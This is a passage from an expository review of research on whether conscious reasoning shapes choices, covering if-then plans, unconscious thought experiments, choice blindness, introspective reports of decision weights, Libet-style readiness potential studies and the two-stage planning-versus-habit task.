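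Conscious thought can even be harmful when people direct it at the details of an action. Expert golfers, for example, perform worse when they attend to how they are moving. Experienced musicians who had to count backwards in sixes could still keep the beat and stay in key, but their improvised melodies were much worse. Baumeister and colleagues conclude that conscious thought is poorly suited to split-second control and is more useful for connecting events spread out in time. In one gambling game, people with a second task seemed to follow the most recent wins and losses, while people without one learned which cards paid best over many rounds.

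This account also answers an objection based on Benjamin Libet's experiments, in which brain activity increased before people reported deciding to move a finger. An earlier cause does not rule out a later one. The philosopher Alfred Mele points out that a match comes before a fuse, but the fuse still helps set off the bomb. Baumeister, Masicampo and Vohs (2015), in *Conscious Thoughts and the Causation of Behavior*, add that people plan many of their actions, few of which are as meaningless as an arbitrary finger movement.

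The same reply applies to the player–character model. Evolution may have given the walker her love of company. But if that love leads her to make a plan, and she goes left because of the plan, the plan is also a cause of her turn.

### If-then plans

The best-studied example of a delayed effect is the implementation intention, or if-then plan. A person whose goal is to swim more might form the plan, "If I reach the fork, then I will turn left." Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011) explain that such a plan links a situation to a response, so that encountering the situation triggers the response.

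Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006), in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, combined 94 independent tests involving more than 8,000 participants. Making an if-then plan improved people's success in reaching their goals by 0.65 standard deviations. If success follows a bell curve, the average person with a plan does better than about 74% of people without one. In a later set of 642 tests, the effect ranged from 0.27 to 0.66 depending on the type of outcome. The effect was larger when people were highly motivated and when they rehearsed the plan.

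Baumeister and colleagues describe an experiment in which all the women intended to examine their breasts for lumps. All of those who made a specific plan reported doing it, compared with about half of the others. In another experiment, encouragement and information about vigorous exercise only slightly raised the number of people who exercised, but making a plan more than doubled it.

If-then plans are hard to classify in a model that divides choices into deliberate and habitual ones. Suppose a walker plans on Sunday evening to turn left on her route the next day, and on Monday she does so without pausing. Her quick turn looks like a habit, but if she has never gone left before, a model that repeats rewarded choices could not predict it. Her response time would also show little sign of deliberation in an evidence accumulation model, because she deliberated the day before.

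One experiment suggests that if-then plans do more than quickly create a habit. It compared them with training that strengthened the association between a cue and a behaviour. Both worked at first, but the plans worked better after a week. In these experiments, though, researchers usually told participants to make a plan, so the results show that conscious plans affect behaviour but not that people would have reasoned their way to those plans by themselves.

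### Choosing while distracted

In their unconscious thought theory, Ap Dijksterhuis and Loran Nordgren accept that people think about difficult choices, but argue that people do this better unconsciously. They claim that conscious thought can handle only a few facts at once, whereas unconscious thought can weigh many. In their view, someone choosing between complicated options should therefore study them, do something else for a while, and then choose.

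In the standard test, people see 48 statements, one at a time, describing 12 features of each of four cars. One car has more good features than the others. Half of the participants then think carefully about the cars for a few minutes, while the other half do a puzzle. In the best-known experiment, 60% of the distracted people chose the best car, compared with 25% of those who had deliberated (Newell and Shanks, 2014, *Unconscious influences on decision making*). Each group had only 20 people, so these percentages represent 12 people and 5 people.

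Other researchers often failed to reproduce the result. In *New findings on unconscious versus conscious thought in decision making*, Acker (2008) tested 98 students, combined the results of 17 experiments and found little evidence that distraction helps. Supporters replied that the effect appears only under certain conditions. For example, it should be stronger when the distraction is a word-search puzzle rather than anagrams, and when people see all the features of one car before moving on to the next.

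*On making the right choice* (Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues, 2015) reports a much larger experiment that met these conditions. Each of 399 students chose once between four cars and once between four apartments, after deliberating in one case and after a word-search puzzle in the other. The best option had nine good features out of twelve, two others had six, and the worst had three. Students chose the best option 58.2% of the time after deliberating and 61.9% of the time after the puzzle, a difference small enough to be due to chance. For each student's first choice alone, the figures were 55.6% and 55.2%.

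They also compared the hypothesis that distraction had no effect on those first choices with the hypothesis that it had an effect about as large as supporters had found in six earlier experiments, where 62% of distracted people and 31% of deliberators chose correctly. The new results were 7.83 times as likely under the first hypothesis.

Nieuwenstein and colleagues then combined 61 results, including their own. On average, distraction had a small advantage of 0.15 standard deviations. But the significant results in its favour came from small studies, which suggests that small studies with the opposite result had gone unpublished. When they used a standard method to estimate and fill in the missing results, the advantage fell to 0.018, practically zero.

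The failure of unconscious thought theory doesn't show that deliberation helps, since the students who deliberated did no better than the distracted ones. Those who could think for as long as they liked took only 23 seconds on average. Nieuwenstein and colleagues suggest that most people had already made up their minds while reading about the options. If so, they had done their thinking before the researchers tried to control it. Newell and Shanks note that even researchers who reject this explanation found that 60% of their participants had decided while reading.

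The definition of the best car is also questionable. In the original experiment, plenty of cup holders counted as much as good fuel economy, so someone who sensibly ignored the cup holders could be marked wrong. Marius Usher and colleagues avoided this problem by building a different set of cars for each person from that person's own ratings of the features. Almost 70% of distracted people then chose their best car, compared with fewer than 30% of deliberators. This is the strongest result in the theory's favour, but the experiment was small, and because it had no group who chose immediately, it can't show whether distraction improved people's choices or several minutes of compulsory thinking made them worse.

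### Testing whether people were unaware

Newell and Shanks criticize research on unconscious influences more broadly, arguing that many tests of awareness are too weak to show that people were unaware of what influenced their choices. A good test is reliable, so a wish to please the researcher doesn't affect the answers. It covers the information that guided the choice, and it is given during the choice or soon afterwards. It is also sensitive, giving people every chance to show what they know.

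Their clearest example is the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players draw cards from four decks. Two decks pay $100 a card but include such large losses that players lose $25 a card on average. The other two pay $50 a card but have smaller losses, so players gain $25 a card on average. In 1997, Antoine Bechara and colleagues reported that players began to favor the better decks before they knew which ones were better. When asked what they knew and felt about the game, no player reported even a hunch before the 30th card.

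Tiago Maia and James McClelland later asked players more specific questions, such as how they would rate each deck and how much they expected to win from it. After only 20 cards, 80% of players gave their highest rating to a good deck. In these experiments, players generally don't start to favour the good decks until about the 40th card, so their knowledge seems to come before their good choices. The early preference that Bechara and colleagues reported was also not statistically significant.

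Researchers can just as easily ask about the wrong cause. Newell and Shanks imagine someone who orders spinach because she believes it is healthy. Her belief comes from something her mother told her years ago, which she has forgotten. She can still correctly report that the belief is why she ordered the spinach. A researcher who asked only about her mother's advice would wrongly conclude that the choice was unconscious.

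Critics of the player–character model could use the same argument. The walker may have turned left because she loves lakes, even if she doesn't know how that love began. But the argument doesn't help if a hidden wish to see her friends would have made her turn left even without her love of lakes.

Newell and Shanks conclude that there is little convincing evidence of unconscious influences in the areas they reviewed. McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014) agree about an intelligent unconscious, but warn against concluding that there are no unconscious influences at all. Their warning seems right, because a weak test of awareness does not establish whether unconscious influences exist.

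### Correct at the first attempt

Experiments on reasoning puzzles pose a more serious challenge to the fourth view. In the traditional account, a person who solves the bat-and-ball puzzle first thinks of 10 cents, then deliberates and corrects the answer to 5 cents. If people solve such puzzles this way, deliberation is important for correcting wrong first answers.

Bago and De Neys (2017) tested the traditional account by asking people to answer each problem twice. People gave their first answer under time pressure while a second task took up their working memory, which left little opportunity to deliberate. They then saw the problem again and could take as long as they liked over a final answer. Many people were right both times, whereas a person who corrects an intuition should be wrong the first time and right the second.

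In a later experiment of this kind, 908 people solved puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem. More than half of the final correct answers had been correct from the start. *Reasoning and cognitive control fast and slow* extends the finding to much simpler tasks, including the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word such as "red" printed in blue. Beucler (2025) asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Most people answer "two", missing that the Ark was Noah's. Those who noticed the mistake did not necessarily need to deliberate to do so.

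The pattern also appears in economic games, which matters because most choices, unlike puzzles, have no right answer. When people chose between keeping money and sharing it, most had made the same choice at first, whether their final choice was generous or selfish.

These results suggest that deliberation corrects people less often than psychologists had thought. People often spend the extra time thinking and then give the same answer. They may be checking it or finding reasons for it, though someone who still says that the ball costs 10 cents after a minute's thought has probably not checked that answer well.

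But "more than half" can lead readers to underestimate how much thinking contributes. Suppose 100 people end up with the right answer and 60 of them had it at first. If nobody switched from right to wrong, thinking raised the number of correct answers from 60 to 100, an increase of two-thirds.

A correct first answer may also depend on earlier deliberation. Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2022), in *Debiasing System 1*, gave people short lessons in the logic of problems that often mislead them. In one type, a group might contain 995 accountants and 5 surfers, and a randomly picked member loves the beach. That person is still probably an accountant, because accountants far outnumber surfers. After the training, people did better even on their fast first answers, so an explanation they had consciously followed had changed their intuitions.

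Such learning seems to be rare when people have no teacher. In *Do we de-bias ourselves?*, Raoelison and De Neys gave people 50 problems, a mix of bat-and-ball puzzles and easier versions. Most people's answers stayed wrong throughout, both before and after thinking. The few who learned to correct themselves could immediately apply what they had learned.

The experiments with two answers therefore measure how much people gain from thinking about a problem at that moment, not how much thinking they did last week or at school shaped their quick answers. The practised players in Economides and colleagues' experiment may also have reasoned more easily because of earlier effort.

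### When more thinking helps

Several experiments have found that extra thinking improves people's judgements. In one, 1,635 people judged political news headlines quickly, then again with time to think. They believed false headlines less the second time, while their belief in true ones hardly changed.

People also reason less logically when they are busy. Suppose someone argues that sparrows can swim because everything with wings can swim and sparrows have wings. The conclusion follows from the premises, although the first premise is false. Baumeister and colleagues describe an experiment in which people made more mistakes about such arguments when they had a second task to do. In other experiments, people reasoned better if they expected a reward for correct answers and knew they would have to explain them. Unconsciously reminding people of the idea of being logical did not help.

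Explaining an answer can also improve it. In one study, people solved a puzzle by moving disks between stacks, and those who had to give a reason for each move did better than those who worked silently. An analysis of many such studies found that explaining their thinking slowed people down but improved their performance, whereas merely saying their thoughts aloud made no difference. Haidt's model treats giving reasons mainly as something people do after they have judged, but the people in these studies had to give reasons while they were still deciding.

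Whether deliberation helps seems to depend on knowledge. In a study of difficult medical cases that Newell and Shanks discuss, expert doctors who worked through a structured set of questions made 50% more accurate diagnoses than when they answered immediately. Less experienced doctors did better when they answered immediately. Distraction is not a dependable alternative for either group. Attempts to show that it helps doctors have produced inconsistent results, according to *A critical review and meta-analysis of the unconscious thought effect* (2015).

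### What a model would need

If conscious reasoning often affects later choices, a model needs a record of the plans a person has made, as well as the options in front of her now. Suppose a doctor tells the walker that swimming would help her bad back, so she plans to turn left at the fork. When she gets there, the smell of coffee makes the village seem better by 1. With a β of 2, she would go left only 12% of the time without the plan. If she remembers the plan on 60% of days and always follows it when she does, the probability that she goes left is

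0.6 + 0.4 × 0.12 = 0.65

A Boltzmann model with the same β but no plans would match her choices by wrongly assigning the lake a value about 0.31 higher than the village's. If a second doctor then convinces her that swimming is bad for her back, she drops the plan, and the probability that she goes left falls to 12% at once. The simpler model would keep predicting 65% until it had been fitted to enough new turns to change its values.

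The better model therefore also has to store the reason for the plan and drop the plan when the reason no longer holds. There is evidence that reasons can affect behaviour without changing how people feel. In an experiment that Baumeister and colleagues describe, people received an insulting evaluation and became angry and aggressive towards the evaluator. Some of them then learned that the evaluator had misread the rating scale and had meant to praise them. They stayed angry but behaved much less aggressively. A model in which anger alone determined behaviour would not have predicted that the explanation would reduce their aggression.

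How much people deliberate should also vary with the situation. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, proposes that intuition can produce several competing answers, and that people start to deliberate when none is clearly the strongest. If so, a fixed α like the one in Masatlioglu and Vu's formula would overstate how often people deliberate about easy choices and understate it for close ones.

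Habit matters too. One study of commuters found that concern for the environment had only a modest effect on whether people with an established routine drove to work, but a stronger effect among people who had recently moved house and had to find a new route. The study did not randomly assign people to move, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. But if the disrupted routine was the cause, a model should give the walker's reasons less weight on a path she takes every day than on one she has just discovered.

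## Do people know how and when they chose?

A modeller can include the walker's reasons in a model only after finding out what they are, and the obvious way is to ask her. The third and fourth views differ on how reliable her answer would be. If people can't tell how they chose, their stated reasons are poor data for any model, however much deliberate reasoning it includes. Psychologists have tested whether people can tell by comparing their explanations with what influenced their choices. Neuroscientists have tested a related claim, that people become aware of a choice only after their brains have made it.

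### Explanations that an outsider could have given

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson argue that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices. In one of their studies, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings, arranged in a row, was the best quality. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it could have had an effect, nearly everyone denied it.

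In another study, students memorised pairs of words and then named products of various kinds. Those who had learned the pair "ocean" and "moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. They usually said they named it because it was the best-known brand or because their mothers used it.

Nisbett and Wilson think people explain their own choices using general beliefs about why anyone would make them. If so, an outsider with the same beliefs should explain a choice as well as the person who made it. To test this, they gave students a job applicant's file and varied its details, such as whether she was attractive or had spilled coffee during an interview. The students judged how likeable, sympathetic, flexible and intelligent she was, and estimated how much each detail had affected their judgements. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how such details would affect someone's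 judgement. Their guesses closely matched the students' estimates, and both were accurate only about intelligence.

The stocking study is weaker evidence than it first appears. Since the pairs did not differ, no shopper could have had a good reason for preferring one. A shopper who felt each pair in turn and liked the last one slightly more could also truthfully say that she chose it because it felt best. The pair's position would then be a cause of her impression, like the mother's advice in Newell and Shanks's spinach example. The comparison with outsiders is a better test because it can show whether people know anything about their own choices that others don't.

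### Choice blindness

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues reported an experiment in which people explained choices they had not made. Participants looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and picked the more attractive face in each. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but in three rounds used a card trick to hand over the rejected one instead. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that 87% of these swaps went unnoticed at the time and 70% were still undetected at the end.

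Some participants praised features that only the rejected face had, so they must have made up those reasons after the swap. Others mentioned features of the face they had chosen that were missing from the photograph in their hands, so they may have been remembering their real reasons.

These figures depend on what participants told the researchers, and people don't always mention what they notice. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested this with a computer version of the task. They asked 41 people to choose the more beautiful of two colour photographs, then showed them the wrong one in eight of 30 rounds. Participants pointed out 56% of the swaps as they happened. Afterwards, the researchers explained the trick and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet. Participants identified 115 of the 138 swaps they had not clearly pointed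 out, and wrongly selected about 3% of the pairs that had not been swapped.

Ten participants never mentioned a swap during the task, but afterwards they identified an average of 6.7 of the eight swaps. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong photographs were part of the experiment. Eight said they had given reasons for choosing the photograph on the screen, so they were playing along.

Some participants could have misremembered, but pupil measurements provided further evidence. Pupils widen when people are surprised, and participants' pupils widened more after a swap than after an ordinary round, even when they didn't mention the swap.

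The results were less clear when Grassi and colleagues used black-and-white faces, as Johansson and Hall had. The 23 participants pointed out 60% of the swaps, but later identified only 20 of the 68 they had not mentioned. Their pupils still widened after swaps they never reported. The participants may have noticed these swaps briefly and forgotten them, or their brains may have registered a mismatch they were never aware of. Grassi and colleagues favour the first explanation, but their data on faces fit either.

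A card trick also puts people in a different position from a computer error. Someone holding a photograph has every reason to believe it is the one she chose, and to object she would have to accuse the experimenter of cheating. Grassi and colleagues suspect that many people in the original experiment also noticed more than they admitted, but did not test this. Their own participants spoke up about more than half of the swaps, compared with 13% in the original, so the tasks are not equivalent.

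People also seem to notice more swaps when they care about a choice. Grassi and colleagues cite one study in which children detected about 85% of swaps between familiar brands of chocolate, and another in which people caught almost every change to their answers about misconduct such as cheating in an exam. In Grassi and colleagues' own experiments, participants pointed out more swaps when they had been confident in their choice, but a chance to win money made no difference.

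Even when someone truly misses a swap, she has mainly failed to remember which option she chose. When she chose, she may have known that she preferred one face for its smile. The experiments still show, as Chater argues, that people can give a convincing reason for a choice they never made. A modeller therefore shouldn't trust an explanation just because it comes quickly and sounds plausible.

### Comparing reports with a hundred choices

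In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) tested people's explanations of choices between options that really did differ. They ran five studies with 1,144 participants. In three, people made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films. A table described each option by nine attributes, such as a home's size and kitchen or a film's plot and dialogue. The homes were hypothetical, but people who chose films had to watch a trailer for one of their choices. Afterwards, participants reported how much weight they had given each attribute and what method they had used to decide.

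The method matters because people with the same priorities can choose differently. Suppose a renter gives weights of 0.6 to size, 0.3 to the kitchen and 0.2 to quiet. Home A scores 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3 on these attributes, and home B scores 0.6, 0.9 and 0.5. She could weigh everything, or simplify the choice in one of three ways:

| Method | Home A | Home B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply each score by its weight and add up | 0.66 | 0.73 | B |
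| Look only at size | 0.9 | 0.6 | A |
| Treat all three attributes as equally important | 1.4 | 2.0 | B |
| Give each attribute's whole weight to the better home | 0.6 | 0.5 | A |

Researchers can tell these methods apart from a long series of choices between different pairs, but not from a single choice. Morris and colleagues fitted models of each method, and of combinations of them, to every participant's choices. They found that only 40% of people used the full weighing in the first row. Researchers in the 1970s and 1980s had assumed that everyone did, so they could have marked people wrong for accurately describing a simpler method.

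Morris and colleagues then compared the fitted weights with the reported ones. A correlation of 1 would mean a person's reported weights rose and fell exactly in line with the fitted weights, and 0 would mean the two were unrelated. The average correlation was 0.80 in the first study of homes, 0.86 in the second and 0.57 for films.

About half the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, and they could score almost perfectly by naming it. But the averages remained high without them, at 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. The averages were 0.71, 0.80 and 0.42 across only the three attributes each person weighted most heavily, so people did not earn their scores just by knowing which attributes they had ignored.

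Morris and colleagues described the studies of homes to 147 decision scientists, who predicted a much lower correlation than the studies found, 0.44 on average. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted more. Senior faculty were the least accurate, with an average prediction of 0.32.

Most participants knew roughly what had mattered to them, but they knew less about how they had decided. In the two studies of homes, 35% and 36% described every part of their method correctly, and 47% did so for films. Guessing would have produced a fully correct description about one time in six. The experts accurately predicted the result for homes, with an average estimate of 36%.

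### Choosers against observers

Participants could have inferred their weights from the choices they remembered making, as an outsider would. In the last two studies, Morris and colleagues therefore showed each observer all of one earlier participant's choices and asked for the same report. They paid observers, but not the original participants, a bonus for accurate answers.

The observers still did worse. Their average correlation was lower than the choosers' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. Choosers were also 24% to 35% more likely than observers to name the correct method. This contradicts Nisbett and Wilson's claim that people explain their own choices no better than outsiders can, at least for choices of this kind.

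The choosers may have inferred how they chose from private knowledge about themselves, rather than by introspection. A woman who has always hated small flats could guess that she had weighted size heavily. If such background knowledge explained the results, people with more experience of choosing homes or films should have been more accurate, but they weren't. Observers who resembled their chooser in age and other characteristics did no better than those who didn't. Morris and colleagues think introspection is the most likely explanation, but acknowledge that they haven't ruled out the alternatives.

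The task may have made introspection unusually easy. A table listed every attribute by name, participants had to wait seven seconds before each choice, and the researchers told them at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. Few people choose a home under these conditions. The studies also did not involve motives that people might want to hide, such as racial bias or the wish for status that Simler and Hanson describe.

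The accuracy of individuals' reports also ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance. None of the traits Morris and colleagues measured, including how insightful people thought they were, reliably predicted who would be accurate. A modeller therefore can't select the accurate reports by keeping only those from people who claim to know themselves well.

Parents choosing schools did less well in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*. In one of its studies, the correlation between the importance parents gave an attribute and its weight in their choices averaged only 0.39 over seven attributes. This figure isn't directly comparable with those for homes and films, because it comes from comparing parents with one another on each attribute, whereas Morris and colleagues looked at how each person ranked different attributes. Replacing the parents' fitted weights with their stated ones would have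 changed 16% of 2,828 choices, so their reports were imperfect but still useful for predicting what they would choose.

### Libet's clock

Knowing what mattered in a choice is different from knowing when one made it. In the early 1980s, Libet asked people to flex a wrist or finger whenever they felt like it while watching a spot circle a clock face, and then to report where the spot had been when they first felt the urge to move. Scalp electrodes recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity that begins up to two seconds before such movements.

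*Stoicism, mindfulness, and the brain* reports that in Libet's experiment, brain activity began to build up about 350 milliseconds before people reported the intention to move. Many researchers concluded that the brain had already decided and that the conscious decision was an afterthought. Libet thought that a person could still consciously stop the movement.

The clock measures only when people felt the urge to move. *The performance of mind* points out that before the build-up began, they had already consciously agreed to move at some point in each round. Similarly, someone might decide at breakfast to walk to the lake that day without setting a time. Even if she later gets up without knowing exactly when she decided to do so, her walk still results from the decision she made at breakfast.

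### Predicting a button press from a brain scan

A difference of a few hundred milliseconds might be an error in reading the clock. In *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (2008), Soon, Brass and colleagues looked for much earlier signs of a decision, and for signs of which option a person would choose. People lay in a scanner watching letters that changed every half second. Whenever they felt the urge, they pressed a left or right button, and then reported which letter had been on the screen when they decided. They usually reported deciding within a second of the press.

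Soon and colleagues trained a program to recognise patterns of brain activity that came before left and right presses, and tested it on presses left out of the training. A region at the front of the brain contained information about which press would follow seven seconds before the reported decision. Because the scanner measures changes in blood oxygen, which lag behind brain activity, they estimate that the true lead was up to ten seconds.

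According to *Timing and awareness of movement decisions*, the early predictions were right only 55% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This accuracy doesn't show whether the brain had already settled each choice. It may have, and the scanner may have measured the activity poorly. But if early activity only made one button 60% likely, and the person decided at the last moment, a program that read the activity perfectly would also be right 60% of the time.

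In *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using UItra-High Field fMRI*, Bode, He and colleagues (2011) repeated the task with a more powerful scanner. The predictive patterns became more stable as the reported decision approached, which suggests the choice was still taking shape. Participants said in questionnaires that they had decided spontaneously and had not been aware of a decision developing.

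The researchers behind the first scanner study said in a press release from Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, a German science news service, that they did not yet know where the brain makes the final decision or whether a person can reverse a decision it has prepared. Why Evolution Is True's *The “free will” experiment* (2010) quotes an interview in which John-Dylan Haynes, one of the researchers, acknowledged that choices between houses or jobs are hard to study in a scanner.

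Soon and colleagues asked people to press a left or right button without planning their presses or following any pattern, and selected participants who naturally pressed both about equally often. This removed every reason for preferring one button, so the experiment could not show how reasons affect people's choices.

### Noise that looks like preparation

The usual reading of Libet's result assumes that the readiness potential shows the brain preparing to move. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, instead explain it with an evidence accumulation model whose input is mostly random noise, because the participants have no evidence about when to move. Agreeing to take part brings the running total fairly close to the threshold. The noise then pushes the total up and down until it happens to cross the threshold,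 and the person moves.

Averaging makes this drifting noise look like preparation. Suppose waves in a harbour occasionally spill over the sea wall. Even if the spills happen by chance, the average water level in the seconds before them will rise smoothly to the top of the wall, because the average leaves out the times when the water rose partway and fell back. Researchers calculate the readiness potential in the same way, by lining up their recordings at the moment of movement and averaging backwards.

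Schurger and colleagues chose the model's settings to match how long people waited before moving. With the same settings, the model closely reproduced the average brain signal until about 150 milliseconds before the movement.

They also tested a new prediction in rounds where people had to press the button as soon as they heard a click, which came at a random moment. People should respond quickly if the noise happened to be near the threshold when the click came. The fastest responses did follow a build-up that had started well before the click, although nobody could have been preparing for a click they couldn't predict.

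On this account, people decide to move when the total crosses the threshold, not when the build-up starts. Schurger and colleagues place the crossing roughly 150 milliseconds before the movement. Their participants reported feeling the urge, on average, 152 milliseconds before they moved, so the long gap between decision and awareness largely disappears.

Later work supports part of this account. In *Probing for intentions*, Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025) replaced the clock with a tone at a random moment. When people heard it, they had to stop themselves from moving and say whether they had already been preparing to. Earlier studies using similar questions had found that the readiness potential built up before people answered yes. Gavenas and colleagues separated out the rounds in which the tone came too late to stop people from moving, and only those rounds showed the build-up. When people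 did stop, the signal before the tone was about the same whether or not they said they had been preparing. So the early readiness potential doesn't seem to mark the start of a conscious intention.

Noise may not be the whole explanation. Gavenas and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a steady rise, whose speed varies between movements, can also reproduce the signal's shape and the waiting times. *The readiness potential reflects detailed prediction of action outcome* (Gärtner, Dercksen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the signal also depends on what people expect their button press to produce, which pure noise would not explain.

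### Choices with something at stake

If random noise triggers the movements in Libet's task, the readiness potential should be weaker when people have a reason for choosing one option. Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019), in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, tested this with donations to charity. Eighteen people first rated 50 causes, then saw pairs of organisations and pressed a left or right key. In some blocks, their choice determined which organisation would get $1,000. In others, each organisation would get $500 whichever key they pressed. The screens and movements were the same in both kinds of block.

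People took the consequential choices seriously. They spent an average of 2.3 seconds on them, compared with 1.0 second on the arbitrary ones. Their choices agreed with their earlier ratings 91% of the time when the money depended on the choice, and 52% when it didn't. They also took longer when they had rated the two causes similarly, but only in the consequential blocks.

The slow build-up of the readiness potential was clear before arbitrary choices, when nothing depended on the choice, and absent, or at least much weaker, before consequential ones. To check whether the longer thinking time before consequential choices had blurred the signal, Maoz and colleagues compared each person's faster consequential choices with their slower arbitrary ones. This reduced the time difference to 0.23 seconds, and the result was the same. A different signal, which appears shortly before a movement and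 depends on which hand will make it, was similar in both conditions, so people were preparing to press the key either way.

The study had only 18 people, and five of them still showed a significant build-up before consequential choices, compared with 14 before arbitrary ones. Maoz and colleagues also warn that their result isn't evidence that consciousness plays a larger part in consequential choices. Some other brain activity must come before those choices, and it could be unconscious. But the result does undermine generalizing from Libet's finger movements to choices that people have reasons for.

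The readiness potential can appear before purposeful actions as well as arbitrary ones. In *Neural Mechanisms of Self-Generated Action Sequences*, Seghezzi and Haggard (2026) recorded brain activity in 25 people as they solved a puzzle by moving coloured balls between pegs to match a target. In a comparison condition, people made the same moves by following on-screen instructions. The readiness potential was stronger when people carried out their own solution, particularly before the first move, but the difference had disappeared by the last move.

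Seghezzi and Haggard link the signal to the demands of planning. However, people spent 5.4 seconds on the first move when the solution took four moves and 3.6 seconds when it took two, and the difference in the signal between planned and instructed moves was about the same in both cases. So the signal doesn't seem to measure how much planning a person has done. The experiments also made different comparisons. Maoz and colleagues compared weighed choices with arbitrary ones, while Seghezzi and Haggard compared planned moves with instructed ones.

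Even a strong readiness potential before a planned move wouldn't show that conscious thought came too late to influence the move. Seghezzi and Haggard measured the signal in the last second before a key press, when people had typically spent several seconds on the problem and could already have worked out the whole solution. The signal would come before the movement but after much of the thinking that determined which movement they made.

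### What an accurate report leaves open

An accurate report of how someone chose doesn't prove that their conscious reasons affected the choice, although early brain activity doesn't rule that out. The report could be like Huxley's steam whistle, which reveals what is happening inside the engine without causing any of it. The participants who correctly reported their weights in Morris and colleagues' studies might have decided by thinking about those weights. Or an unconscious process might have done the weighing, and they became aware of part of it.

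Suppose two walkers each give scenery a weight of 0.6 and food a weight of 0.4, and both report this correctly. One stops at a fork, compares the paths on scenery and food, and acts on the result. The other forms her preference without deliberate thought, though she can tell afterwards how much each factor counted. Their reports are equally useful for predicting which paths they will take on similar walks. To find out whose choices depend on deliberation, an experimenter would have to interfere with it, for instance by asking both walkers to keep eight digits in mind at the fork. This should disrupt the first walker's choices more than the second's.

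## How much reasoning do models fitted to choices miss?

Modellers often have only a record of a person's choices, so they can't interfere with the person's thinking to see what changes. They estimate how much the person reasoned by looking for patterns that reasoning would produce and habit would not. Much of this work uses a two-stage task, which Economides and colleagues adapted to study practice and Shahar and colleagues adapted to study response times. Researchers usually conclude from this task that people mix reasoning with habit. If they have the mixture wrong, their models may mislabel some reasoning as habit, or the reverse.

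### The two-stage task

Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, had 17 people play 201 rounds each. In the first stage, the player picked one of two symbols, A or B. A led to a pair of pink options 70% of the time and to a pair of blue options 30% of the time. For B, the percentages were reversed. In the second stage, the player picked one option from that pair, and it either paid out or didn't. Each of the four options had its own chance of paying, and these chances drifted slowly between 25% and 75%, so players had to keep learning. They knew that each symbol usually led to one colour, but had to learn which.

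The most informative rounds are those with a rare transition. Say a player picks A, lands on blue, which is unlikely after A, and wins. A model-free chooser repeats A because a reward followed it. A model-based chooser works out that blue now looks better and that B leads there more reliably, so she switches to B. After a win on pink, both would repeat A.

The arithmetic is short if each colour has a single value that starts at 0.5, and a win moves it halfway to 1. After the win on blue, the model-based values are

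A: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

B: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

The model-free chooser ignores the colours. She raises the value of A from 0.5 to 0.75 and leaves B at 0.5.

Daw and colleagues combined the two kinds of control with the weight w, which Shahar and colleagues later used too:

value = w × model-based value + (1 − w) × model-free value

The median w for their players was 0.39. With that weight, A is worth 0.68 and B is worth 0.57, so the player still leans towards A. She would prefer B only if w were above 0.71. The Boltzmann rule turns these values into probabilities. With a β of 5, close to the median for first-stage choices, the chances of repeating A after a win are:

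| Chooser | Win after the usual transition | Win after a rare transition |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free (w = 0) | 78% | 78% |
| Blend (w = 0.39) | 72% | 64% |
| Model-based (w = 1) | 62% | 38% |

The players' choices resembled the blend. A win made them more likely to repeat their first choice, and this effect was stronger after a usual transition than after a rare one. A model with both kinds of control also fitted better than a model with only one. But the players varied considerably. The middle half had a w between 0.29 and 0.59, and only seven of the 17 showed clear signs of both planning and habit.

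The parameter w weights values within each choice, so a w of 0.39 does not mean that people reasoned on 39% of rounds. Masatlioglu and Vu's α does measure how often the deliberate system decides, but the two are hard to tell apart. A player who planned on 39% of rounds and followed habit on the rest would repeat A after 72% of wins with the usual transition and 62% with the rare one, almost the same rates as a player who blended the two kinds of value on every round.

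Researchers had linked signals in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain, to model-free learning. Using brain scans, Daw and colleagues found that these signals also reflected model-based predictions, especially in players whose choices were more model-based. They suggest that planning may help to train habits. A person could work out a good action once, store it, and later carry it out without planning again. If so, someone with a low w could have done their reasoning earlier, like the walker who decides on Sunday to turn left on Monday.

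The parameter w may also vary within a person. Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) used a two-stage task in *When models matter* to test whether people can learn to rely more on planning where the environment demands it. They concluded that such demands do guide how much people rely on planning. This resembles Alaoui and Penta's proposal that people take more steps of reasoning when more is at stake.

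### Reasoning from a wrong picture

In *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare describe how they accidentally came to doubt the habit part of the blend. While studying habits with a two-stage task, they found effects of reward that neither planning nor habit could explain. They concluded that their participants had misunderstood the task, so they rewrote the instructions as a story with causes and effects. In one version, the player is a musician who travels by magic carpet to one of two mountains and plays for genies, who pay in gold if they are in the mood for music.

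With the story, the evidence of model-free learning disappeared, and people on average behaved much more like pure planners. Feher da Silva and Hare (2020) also reanalysed earlier data and ran simulations. The simulations showed that the usual analysis can score someone as partly habitual when she plans every choice but misunderstands the task.

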